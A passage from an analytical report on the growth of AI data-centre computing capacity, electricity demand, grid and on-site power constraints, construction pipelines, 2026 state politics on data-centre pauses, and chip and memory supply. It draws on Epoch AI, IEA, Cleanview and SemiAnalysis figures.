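A disclosed chip count is more reliable. SpaceX's stock-market filing described two clusters at Colossus 2 with 110,000 Nvidia chips each, and a later expansion of at least 220,000 more. The servers for all these chips drew about 830 megawatts. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts, and counting each chip as 2.53 H100s gives 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the site's power at about 850 megawatts from its cooling equipment and about 900 from its gas turbines, which are 10% and 5% below the estimate from the filing.

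New Carlisle is harder to assess because Amazon cools it without large external units. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates when the site's buildings opened partly from when their roofs were finished. For the two newest, the researchers assumed that a building starts operating five months after its roof is finished, then added four months because some equipment was incomplete. This gave an opening date of 19 October 2026, although the latest satellite image was from June. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 in early November depended on that estimated date, because without the two buildings it would have had 910 megawatts, less than the 946 then listed for Colossus 2.

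The researchers are more cautious about a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data-centre company QTS. An image from 23 October in Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* shows three buildings that look complete, with all their cooling units installed. But many cars and trucks were still parked beside them, which suggested that workers were testing the equipment, so the database lists the site's current capacity as zero.

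Estimates can change abruptly even when little has happened at the sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents on 6 November because researchers had revised the mix of chips. The site's estimated power hardly changed. Abilene's listed capacity doubled in five days around the end of October, and half of the increase was a correction to the earlier estimate.

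For sites that set a capacity record, Epoch AI expects that 80% of the time its capacity estimate is within a factor of 1.3 of the true value and its date is within three months. For other sites the margins are a factor of 1.5 and six months. Colossus 2 has 45% more capacity than Abilene, so its first place is fairly secure. New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are close enough in capacity that their true order could differ from the estimated one.

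### How much of the world the database covers

The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that customers had received. By June 2026 it covered an estimated 26%, or 5.2 million operating H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September, when the database had 86 sites, and the estimate for early December is 46%.

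Much of this increase came from adding sites to the database, so the database's total is a poor measure of how fast the world's capacity is growing. The latest estimate of the share of world capacity it covers has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the world could have from 1.3 to 3.3 times the capacity of the sites covered.

Most of the missing sites are probably small. Epoch AI generally includes only sites that began operating in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 megawatts of IT power when complete. It looks for the largest sites first, mainly in the United States, and could have missed a very large one elsewhere. It has found no site in China close in capacity to the largest American ones. Huawei's Horinger site had only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in early November.

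The 99 sites in the database at the end of November had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts of total capacity including cooling and other overhead. AI data centres typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, so these sites would draw about 12 to 16 gigawatts.

The database also contains forecasts that can now be checked. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total facility power. The table compares those dates with later estimates, using the announcement's typical 1.3 ratio of facility power to IT power.

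| Site | Predicted date for 1 GW | Outcome by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached in March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached in June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.83 GW |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About 0.88 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | Reached around the start of November |

All five predictions were too early, although changes in the method may explain some of the difference. The forecast for the largest site's computing capacity was much more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about 5% below the current estimate.

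### The record for a single site

From August 2024 to May 2026, the computing capacity of the largest known site grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The next table compares some of the sites that have held this record with Epoch AI's fitted trend line for the period. The trend values from June 2025 onwards are calculated from the line's starting point and growth rate.

| Date | Largest known site | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Trend line |
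|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 170,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 260,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 790,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | 840,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,460,000 |

The last two rows are later than the data used to fit the trend. Colossus 2 was a third above the trend line in June and almost exactly on it in November, so the trend held for at least another six months.

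The growth rate is uncertain because the fit used only ten observations. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed the capacities and dates within their likely errors. The middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling every nine months for the leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. That is within the simulated range, so the newer figure does not show that growth has accelerated. The two studies also measured different things, since Pilz's group followed the ten fastest systems at 16-bit precision, while the newer trend follows one record-holder at 8 bits.

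The record for power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it rose 2.3-fold a year (90% interval 1.9 to 2.7) from August 2024 to June 2026, from 237 megawatts to 946, doubling every ten months. The estimate uses only six records, including two in which New Carlisle broke its own, and simulating errors in the data gave rates from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Extending the fitted line gives about 1,400 megawatts for the end of November, compared with 1,246 at Colossus 2.

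Dividing the two growth rates gives the improvement in peak speed per watt:

3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.43 a year.

At that rate, computing capacity per watt doubles in about 23 months. This is plausible because Pilz's group found growth of 1.34-fold a year, with an upper limit of 1.43. But the two trends are uncertain enough that their quotient alone would be weak evidence. The growth rate also depends on the starting site. Colossus 1 needed 1,390 watts per H100-equivalent in September 2024, and Colossus 2 needs 845, an improvement of only 1.25-fold a year. Google's Papillion site in Nebraska, which held the power record a month before Colossus 1 opened fully, needed almost 3,000 watts. Starting from Papillion would give 1.7-fold growth a year.

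### The expected pause in 2027

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to become much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's site at Goodnight, Texas, to reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November. Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, bringing the computing capacity of the largest site back towards its trend.

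Since then, Colossus 2 has grown from the 1.1 million H100-equivalents expected in June to almost 1.5 million. Epoch AI projected in August that a third building would raise it to 1.82 million in February 2027, when the trend line would reach about 1.9 million. If SpaceXAI meets that date, the pause will start in early 2027 instead of mid-2026.

The return to trend has become less certain. On 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for the completed Cedar Rapids site from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million. It has raised its projection for Hyperion, which its *Meta Hyperion* puts at 4.1 million in the first quarter of 2028. The trend line reaches about 5.3 million at the start of that year. If Hyperion is late and the other projections hold, the record will be less than half the trend value.

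Planned sites fall further short of the power trend. Hyperion, the expansion of New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would all set power records in 2028, but with only about half the power the trend predicts. Epoch AI fitted a line with a change of slope to its six past records and five projected ones, and found growth of 1.5-fold a year after the change. Five projected dates are weak evidence for a slowdown, particularly because construction schedules can change.

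Computing capacity could stay closer to its trend than power does to its own because chips are becoming more efficient. Hyperion's projected 1,632 megawatts would support 4.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 394 watts each, less than half of what Colossus 2 needs, so Meta would have to fill the site with newer chips. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same power would support about 1.9 million.

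### Is the world total growing more slowly?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). The central estimate for the largest single site is also 3.3-fold a year, but it is a separate estimate and covers a different period.

In October Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 became widely available. This is lower than the 3.3-fold rate published in January, but it doesn't show that growth slowed in 2026, because the January rate measures growth in the accumulated stock of computing capacity since 2022, not in quarterly additions. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* confuses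 the two measures by describing the 3.3-fold growth as an increase in "production capacity".

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 show how the two rates are related. The stock tripled that year, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 is set to 1, additions were 2 in 2025 and 2/2.7, or 0.74, in 2024. The row for 2026 assumes that additions grow another 2.5-fold.

| Year | Capacity added | Stock at end of year | Growth of the stock |
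|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.74 | 1 | 3.9× |
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3.0× |
| 2026 (assumed) | 5 | 8 | 2.7× |

The stock's growth rate falls each year even though additions keep growing at nearly the same rate. After the surge of 2023, each year's additions were very large relative to the existing stock. As the stock becomes larger relative to additions, its growth rate falls towards that of the additions.

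Growth therefore slowed sharply after 2023, and the stock is still adjusting to that change. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the growth of new capacity has slowed again since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. Quarterly figures can jump when a new chip arrives. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing capacity of those shipments doubled because the newer chips were faster.

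If 20.2 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, a 2.7-fold increase would bring the total to roughly 54 million by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 would hold about 2.7% of that, whereas Colossus 1 held about 1.5% of a stock of 6.7 million at the end of 2024. The largest site would therefore have grown somewhat faster than the world's capacity, though most of its growth would match that of the industry.

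### When peak speed is the wrong measure

These growth rates all use peak 8-bit speed, which can be misleading for inference. To produce a token, chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, along with stored results from earlier in the conversation. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second but read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes, so it can perform roughly 590 operations for each byte it reads. Each parameter occupies one byte at this precision and needs two operations per token. A chip serving one user at a time would therefore use only about 0.3% of its peak speed.

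Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. But each conversation has its own stored results, which the chip has to read separately. These results grow with the length of the text, which makes memory especially important for agents that work through long documents or programs.

Agentic inference capacity need not grow in step with peak speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that it was growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit capacity, so agentic inference capacity per H100-equivalent rose about 1.8-fold a year.

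Even this faster growth may not keep up with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models the cost of serving Kimi K2.6, a large language model, and concludes that a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for agents handling long texts. It predicts that customers who need the best models will pay more, while everyday users will move to smaller ones. The smaller models might soon match today's best, because training and inference are becoming more efficient.

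## Electricity, construction and local consent, 2024–2026

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Consumption rose 17% that year, and 50% at sites that specialise in AI, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts data centres' electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, after five years of growth at 12% a year. That growth rate implies about 235 terawatt-hours in 2019, which is much closer to the Masanet group's estimate of 205 for 2018 than to Hintemann's estimate of 400 for 2020.

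*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. The laboratory's previous report put their use at about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, according to an excerpt on the blog Green Risks (2026). Use therefore roughly tripled between 2016 and 2024.

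| Area and source | Year | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| World (IEA) | 2024 | 415 | 47 GW |
| World (IEA) | 2025 | 485 | 55 GW |
| World (IEA projection) | 2030 | 950 | 108 GW |
| United States (Smith and colleagues) | 2024 | 192 | 22 GW |
| United States (Smith and colleagues, projection) | 2030 | 649 | 74 GW |

The two projections for 2030 are hard to reconcile. Smith's group expects the United States alone to use 649 terawatt-hours, two-thirds of the IEA's world total, while the IEA's 2025 projection for the country was about 430. Both groups start from forecasts of server shipments, but Smith's group assumed that all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, go to American sites, because it had no data on chips sent elsewhere. Unlike the IEA, it also made no allowance for future shortages of grid power. Its figure is best read as what the expected chips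 would use if all of them got power.

Smith and colleagues give a full range of 521 to 843 terawatt-hours. The assumption about how heavily chips are used during inference has the largest effect. Raising both the chips' utilisation and their idle power from 20% to 30% adds 133 terawatt-hours, about as much as all US data centres used in the early 2020s.

### Why consumption is rising again

In the 2010s, operators held electricity use nearly flat by moving work from idle servers onto busy ones and by wasting less power on cooling. They have less room to do either with AI. Smith's group assumes that servers used for training are already 80% utilised, and efficient hyperscale sites use only about 7% of their electricity for cooling. The IEA expects servers with AI chips to account for almost half of the growth in consumption to 2030, and ordinary servers for about a fifth.

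According to the IEA, more efficient chips and software have cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Using AI to answer every conventional internet search with a short text would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of data centres' total electricity use.

People increasingly use AI to generate video and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer. If one request in a hundred takes a thousand times as much energy as the others, the average request takes about 11 times as much as an ordinary one, enough to cancel a tenfold efficiency gain made over a year.

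### Waiting for the grid

A company that wants a gigawatt from the grid has to apply to the local utility or grid operator. Engineers then check whether existing power stations and lines can serve the site when demand is highest. If they can't, someone has to build more. The table gives typical waiting times from the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), except for the transmission line figure, which comes from earlier IEA work.

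| Item | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 1–2 years |
| Transformers, which change the voltage | 2–3 years |
| New transmission line | 4–8 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | Up to 5–10 years in many places |

Speculative applications lengthen the queue. Developers often pursue several sites while intending to build on only one, and a utility can't easily tell which one they will choose. Pennsylvania's government counted reports of more than 100 proposed data centres. Governor Josh Shapiro said dozens would probably never be built because they lacked financing, power or customers, according to the Associated Press' *Governors' Races are Being Increasingly Buffeted by The Toxic Politics* (2026).

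Even for real projects, operators tend to request more power than they use, because they fill buildings with servers gradually and keep a margin for equipment failures and maintenance. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only about half of their connection capacity on average. They project that average use will reach 74 gigawatts in 2030, which would require 148 gigawatts of connections at that rate.

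### Building a power station on site

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, almost always from natural gas. A gas plant for one data centre needs many spare turbines, because a single turbine is available only 85–95% of the time and operators aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time.

Suppose a one-gigawatt site needs 20 turbines of 50 megawatts each, and each turbine is available 90% of the time and fails independently of the others. With 20 turbines, all of them would be working at once only 12% of the time. To have at least 20 running 99.999% of the time, the owner needs 32. That is 1.6 gigawatts of equipment for one gigawatt of demand, within the range of 1.3 to 1.7 that Spencer and Singh give. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so the owner may also need stored fuel or diesel generators.

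Spencer and Singh put the price of 50-megawatt turbines at $2,500 per kilowatt, so 32 would cost $4 billion. If the owner spreads this over 20 years at 7% interest and the site draws 70% of its maximum load on average, the plant and its upkeep cost about 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour before fuel. The 12 spare turbines account for 2.5 cents of that. But an advanced AI data centre costs $40–50 billion per gigawatt including its chips, so the power station adds only 8–10%, which a developer may well accept to open years earlier.

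Whether on-site power is faster depends on how soon developers can get turbines. Worldwide turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and an analyst quoted by the American Public Power Association reports lead times of up to five to seven years. Developers have turned to smaller turbines, piston engines and fuel cells. SpaceXAI bought or leased nearly 60 turbines, with a combined capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, for its two Memphis sites. That was most of the generating capacity at the four data centres with on-site power that American developers had built in 18 months, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* by Cleanview, which sells data on energy and data-centre projects.

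The planned capacity is far larger. Spencer and Singh count more than 75 gigawatts of on-site gas plants under construction or in development for data centres, mostly in the United States. They could track 50 gigawatts of this in satellite images, which showed no sign of work on the ground for about three-quarters of it in February 2026. They expect 15 to 27 gigawatts to be supplying data centres by 2030. Cleanview (2026) expects about 3 gigawatts to be operating in the United States at the end of 2026. Current schedules would bring the total to 13 gigawatts a year later, but Cleanview doubts that developers will meet them, partly because of permits. New Mexico, for example, blocked a pipeline for the planned 2.45-gigawatt gas plant at a site for OpenAI and Oracle.

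Technology companies have also signed agreements for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, but the first reactors won't operate until around 2030. Restarting an old reactor is quicker. Microsoft has agreed to buy 835 megawatts from a unit at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, whose owner hopes to restart it in 2027. Contracts for wind and solar power can pay for new plants, but data centres still need a grid connection because the plants may be far away and may not produce electricity when it is needed.

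### Batteries and agreements to use less

The chips in a training run calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, faster than a power station can adjust. At a one-gigawatt site, that is a swing of more than 500 megawatts. Batteries absorb these swings by charging when the chips pause and discharging when they resume. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

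Batteries can also help a site connect sooner. Utilities build enough lines and power stations for the few hours a year when demand is highest, which leaves spare capacity the rest of the time. Under a "non-firm" connection, the operator agrees to draw less from the grid during those hours in return for earlier access. A site that shut down completely for 50 hours a year would lose 0.6% of its computing time, and it could lose less by running on batteries or generators, or by moving work to another site. The IEA recommends such agreements, but they solve only the problem of peak demand, so a site that no line reaches still has to wait for one.

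### Why dense racks need liquid cooling

AI chips work faster together when the cables between them are short, so manufacturers pack dozens into one rack. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then have the peak demand of 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, or 600 kilowatts if each boiler produces 20. The figure for a Google rack in the early 2000s was 10 kilowatts.

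The flow needed to carry this heat away is

flow = heat / (heat capacity per cubic metre × temperature rise).

Air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic metre for each degree it warms. If it warms by 15 degrees as it passes through the rack, removing 600 kilowatts of heat takes 33 cubic metres of air a second. To pass through a rack front of 1.2 square metres, that air would have to move at about 100 kilometres an hour. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per cubic metre, so less than 10 litres a second would be enough. Operators therefore pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips.

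The cooling liquid can circulate in a closed loop without being used up, but the heat still has to leave the building. Evaporating water outside uses less electricity but more water than blowing air over radiators. A site's demand for water therefore depends mostly on the equipment outside the building.

### From ground works to one gigawatt

Epoch AI measures construction time from the first visible land clearing to the date when a campus can draw one gigawatt, including cooling and other overhead. For the sites it tracked in 2025, the estimates ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, with two years a reasonable middle figure. Most of the end dates were forecasts, so the actual times may be longer.

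Builders can save time by using tents instead of conventional buildings. The first five buildings at Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years each. In spring 2026 the company began putting up five large tents there, and satellite images soon showed all of them standing, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*. Two off-grid gas plants of 200 megawatts each will power them. Work on the plants began about a year before Cleanview's article and was nearly complete when it was published, so the plants took longer to build than the tents.

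### How much is under construction

In November 2026 Cleanview (2026) counted 58 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in the United States, almost as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. It dates the start of construction from satellite images that show foundations and steel, so the count excludes sites where land has only been cleared.

| Period | Capacity started | Buildings |
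|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | About 5 GW | – |
| April–June 2026 | 11.7 GW | 96 |
| July–September 2026 | 8.4 GW | 65 |
| October 2026 | 4.6 GW | – |

Construction starts fell 28% in the third quarter of 2026, but they were 55% higher than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on record. Three large buildings accounted for more than a third of October's total. If their builders had started a month earlier, the third-quarter decline would have been 14%. Because a few large projects can change the quarterly figures this much, one weak quarter is weak evidence of the trend.

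Developers started building 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the latest 12 months and about half as much in the 12 months before. The total of 57 gigawatts is almost exactly the amount now under construction, which suggests that a typical building takes about two years to finish.

Cleanview's count includes data centres for ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so the 58 gigawatts can't be converted directly into a number of AI chips. Its coverage has also changed. Construction Dive (2026), using Cleanview's data, reports that the number of operating projects rose 124% between March and August 2026. Developers can't have opened that many data centres in five months, so most of the increase must come from existing sites that Cleanview added to its database. Cleanview's figures for construction starts should be more reliable because it has filled in their history back to 2017.

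Other counts are much lower. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* (2026) found 23 gigawatts under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the United States. The property company CBRE found 7.5 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, but counted only the eight largest North American markets, according to UA.News' *Winners of US gubernatorial elections promise to limit data centers* (2026). The research company Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research company, disputes this and says two hyperscalers alone were building more than that.

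### Two forecasts for 2027

In SemiAnalysis's *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast that companies will add more than 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide in 2027, which they say is about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. The investor Brad Gerstner called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 gigawatts too aggressive and said his hunch was about 25.

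Construction time could explain most of the difference. If American buildings take two years, those that open in 2027 are the ones developers began in 2025, roughly 22 gigawatts according to Cleanview's figures. If they take 18 months, those that open in 2027 are the ones begun between mid-2025 and mid-2026, or about 33 gigawatts. Assuming that the United States still has three-quarters of the world's construction, these figures imply 29 or 44 gigawatts worldwide. This calculation is crude, since the companies may define capacity differently, but it shows that both forecasts are roughly consistent with the construction record.

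SemiAnalysis's best evidence is images of 40 campuses where more than 24 gigawatts of capacity is at an advanced stage of construction and due in 2027. If these campuses open on time, they will almost reach Gerstner's figure without counting several hundred other sites that SemiAnalysis says are also well advanced, so his figure looks too low. Reaching 50 gigawatts is less certain. SemiAnalysis reports labour problems, late equipment and difficulty raising money, although it says its forecast allows for them. A shortage of memory could also leave finished buildings partly empty. Spencer and Singh cite an estimate that memory production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027.

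SemiAnalysis and Cleanview sell detailed versions of these data, so they benefit from interest in a building boom. Their counts may still be right, and satellite images are better evidence than companies' announcements, but outsiders can't check most of the site-level figures.

### The case of residents and of builders

In a Gallup poll of May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. Residents object to the loss of farmland and open space, to noise, and to competition for water. Some also complain that developers negotiate in secret under non-disclosure agreements. Developers find it difficult to build away from towns. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), reports that 19 of 21 large American AI sites under construction were within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people.

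The most widespread complaint is about electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on lines and power stations and sells 10 terawatt-hours of electricity, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours and the existing equipment can supply it, the cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year, the cost rises to 11.7 cents for everyone, unless regulators charge the extra to the data centre. Residents can also end up paying for equipment that a utility builds for a data centre that never opens.

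Kauf compared electricity prices and demand in American states and other places from 2019 to 2024 and found that growing demand did not necessarily come with higher prices. Most of the largest AI sites opened later, so this is weak evidence about their effects. Residents are right to worry where spare capacity is scarce, but rules on who pays would address the problem more directly than a ban. Shapiro, for instance, no longer gives projects faster permits or a tax exemption unless their developers plan to pay the full cost of their electricity, limit water use and win local approval.

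Builders argue that data centres bring investment and that restrictions will drive it elsewhere. In New York, the Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, accused the state of turning away "the fastest-growing industry in the world". But Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred the governor's temporary pause to a stricter bill from the legislature, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). After the November elections, OpenAI published commitments to the communities around its sites and asked lawmakers for clear rules, according to the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026).

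### Pauses and the November 2026 elections

In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused data centres of 50 megawatts or more for a year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott suspended approvals for new grid connections in August while regulators audited proposed projects, and extended the pause to state permits in September. Critics quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) said his order had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and exempted most mid-size projects.

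Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium on new data centres. She can extend his pause by executive order, but ending the industry's tax breaks will probably need the support of the Republican-controlled state Senate. Candidates who supported pauses also won in Ohio and Georgia. In New Mexico, Deb Haaland promised that on her first day in office she would halt new large projects until the state adopted protections. KANW's *New Mexico Dem governor nominee Haaland announces data center moratorium executive order* (2026) lists her conditions, including renewable power that developers build themselves, closed-loop cooling and a ban on non-disclosure agreements.

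Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause on new data centres, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. Those states have 159 gigawatts of planned capacity, including 88 in Texas. Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and supporters of limits won at least 36. The measures directly affect projects totalling less than 2 gigawatts, but the results may make other local officials more cautious.

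The pledges mostly concern projects whose construction hasn't begun. The 58 gigawatts under construction are much less exposed to them, except at sites that still need a permit for their power supply. Most of OpenAI's Project Jupiter campus in New Mexico is under construction, for example, but the air permit for its gas plant is still pending. In the nine states, 56 gigawatts of planned capacity would get at least some of its power from on-site gas plants, so a governor could delay it without banning data centres.

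If construction takes about two years, a pause on new starts in 2027 would reduce capacity mainly from 2029. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), a trade analysis, estimates that 46 to 70 gigawatts in seven states could slip beyond 2030 or never be built. Much of that might have failed anyway. Cleanview's percentages imply about 387 gigawatts of planned capacity nationwide, and at the past year's pace it would take ten years to start building it all. Developers can also move projects to states without a pause, such as West Virginia, where builders started work on a 720-megawatt data centre for Anthropic, the largest building started in October.

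## Chips and memory, 2023–2026

A finished data centre can't do any work until it has chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that in 2027 and 2028, shortages of memory and processors could hold back AI computing more than shortages of buildings and power.

### From design to finished chip

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 is a package of several pieces of silicon, or dies, from different factories. Nvidia designs the processor, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. It builds the circuits in layers on a round silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that use it.

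TSMC then cuts the wafer into dies. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $17,500 to $20,000. It yields dozens of usable dies, so each die costs a few hundred dollars. A die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, the area that a lithography machine can expose at once.

The processor also needs a fast supply of data. Ordinary memory sits elsewhere on the circuit board, so relatively few wires can connect it to the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

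In advanced packaging, the manufacturer mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. A B200 contains two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. A fault during packaging can ruin all of them, so each failure costs more as packages get larger.

ASML can build only a few dozen EUV machines a year, and a new wafer factory takes at least two years to build and equip. Memory makers need new factories too, and each customer has to test a new type of HBM with its processors before buying it in volume. Packaging lines use less demanding machinery, so TSMC could expand them faster. Even with enough factories, supply responds slowly to orders. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the processor dies about ten weeks before a chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before the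 sale.

### Which part was scarcest

| Year | Scarcest part | CoWoS capacity at year-end (wafers a month) | World HBM sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Packaging | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | Packaging, with HBM also short | 35,000–40,000 | $18 billion |
| 2025 | HBM | 65,000–75,000 | $35 billion |
| 2026 | HBM and other memory | 90,000–110,000 | – |

The second column is partly a judgement, because no company publishes a measure of scarcity. The evidence is clearest for 2023. That September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was short of packaging capacity, not processors. TSMC also makes phone and PC processors in its most advanced factories, so AI companies could get more dies by taking a larger share of the output. Few other products used CoWoS packaging, so there was little capacity to take over from them. CoWoS capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, based on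 the midpoints in the table.

HBM sales nearly doubled in 2025, but Epoch AI describes the supply that year as constrained. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI assumes that the share meant for data-centre chips was mainly HBM, which Nvidia had reason to buy early. In December 2025 Micron said it had already sold all the HBM it would make in 2026 and memory would remain scarce beyond that year.

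Large buyers have signed long contracts. Broadcom, which helps Google and other companies design and produce chips, said in March 2026 that it had secured supplies, including HBM, until at least 2028, according to Techzine's *Broadcom*. Such contracts leave less for smaller buyers. The shortage also affects ordinary servers, because memory makers use the same kind of wafers for HBM as for standard memory. When they switch production to HBM, less standard memory reaches the market and server makers pay more for it.

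Spencer and Singh cite a memory limit of about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. That would allow about 63 million H100-equivalents a year if each used 394 watts, as projected for Meta's Hyperion. If sales reach about 34 million in 2026, 2.5 times those of 2025, the memory limit would keep them from doubling in 2027. Fewer H100-equivalents would be possible if many of the chips were less efficient than Hyperion's.

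### Performance per chip and per dollar

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. The chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and their release prices about every five years, so speed per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year. Memory size and bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can read per second) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the number of operations a chip must perform on each byte it reads to run at full speed doubled about every 2.5 years.

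Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' peak performance per dollar grew 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation.

Nearly all of this gain came after mid-2024. Until then, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year; afterwards it roughly doubled each year. A chip's peak speed is fixed when it is designed, and Epoch AI estimates that the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Average performance per dollar therefore changed little until buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of the spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025.

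| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 (H100 = 1) | Spending, Q4 2023 | Spending, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $13.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | – | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | – | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | – | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | – | $1.6 billion |
| All chips counted | 2.3 | $15.5 billion | $60.1 billion |

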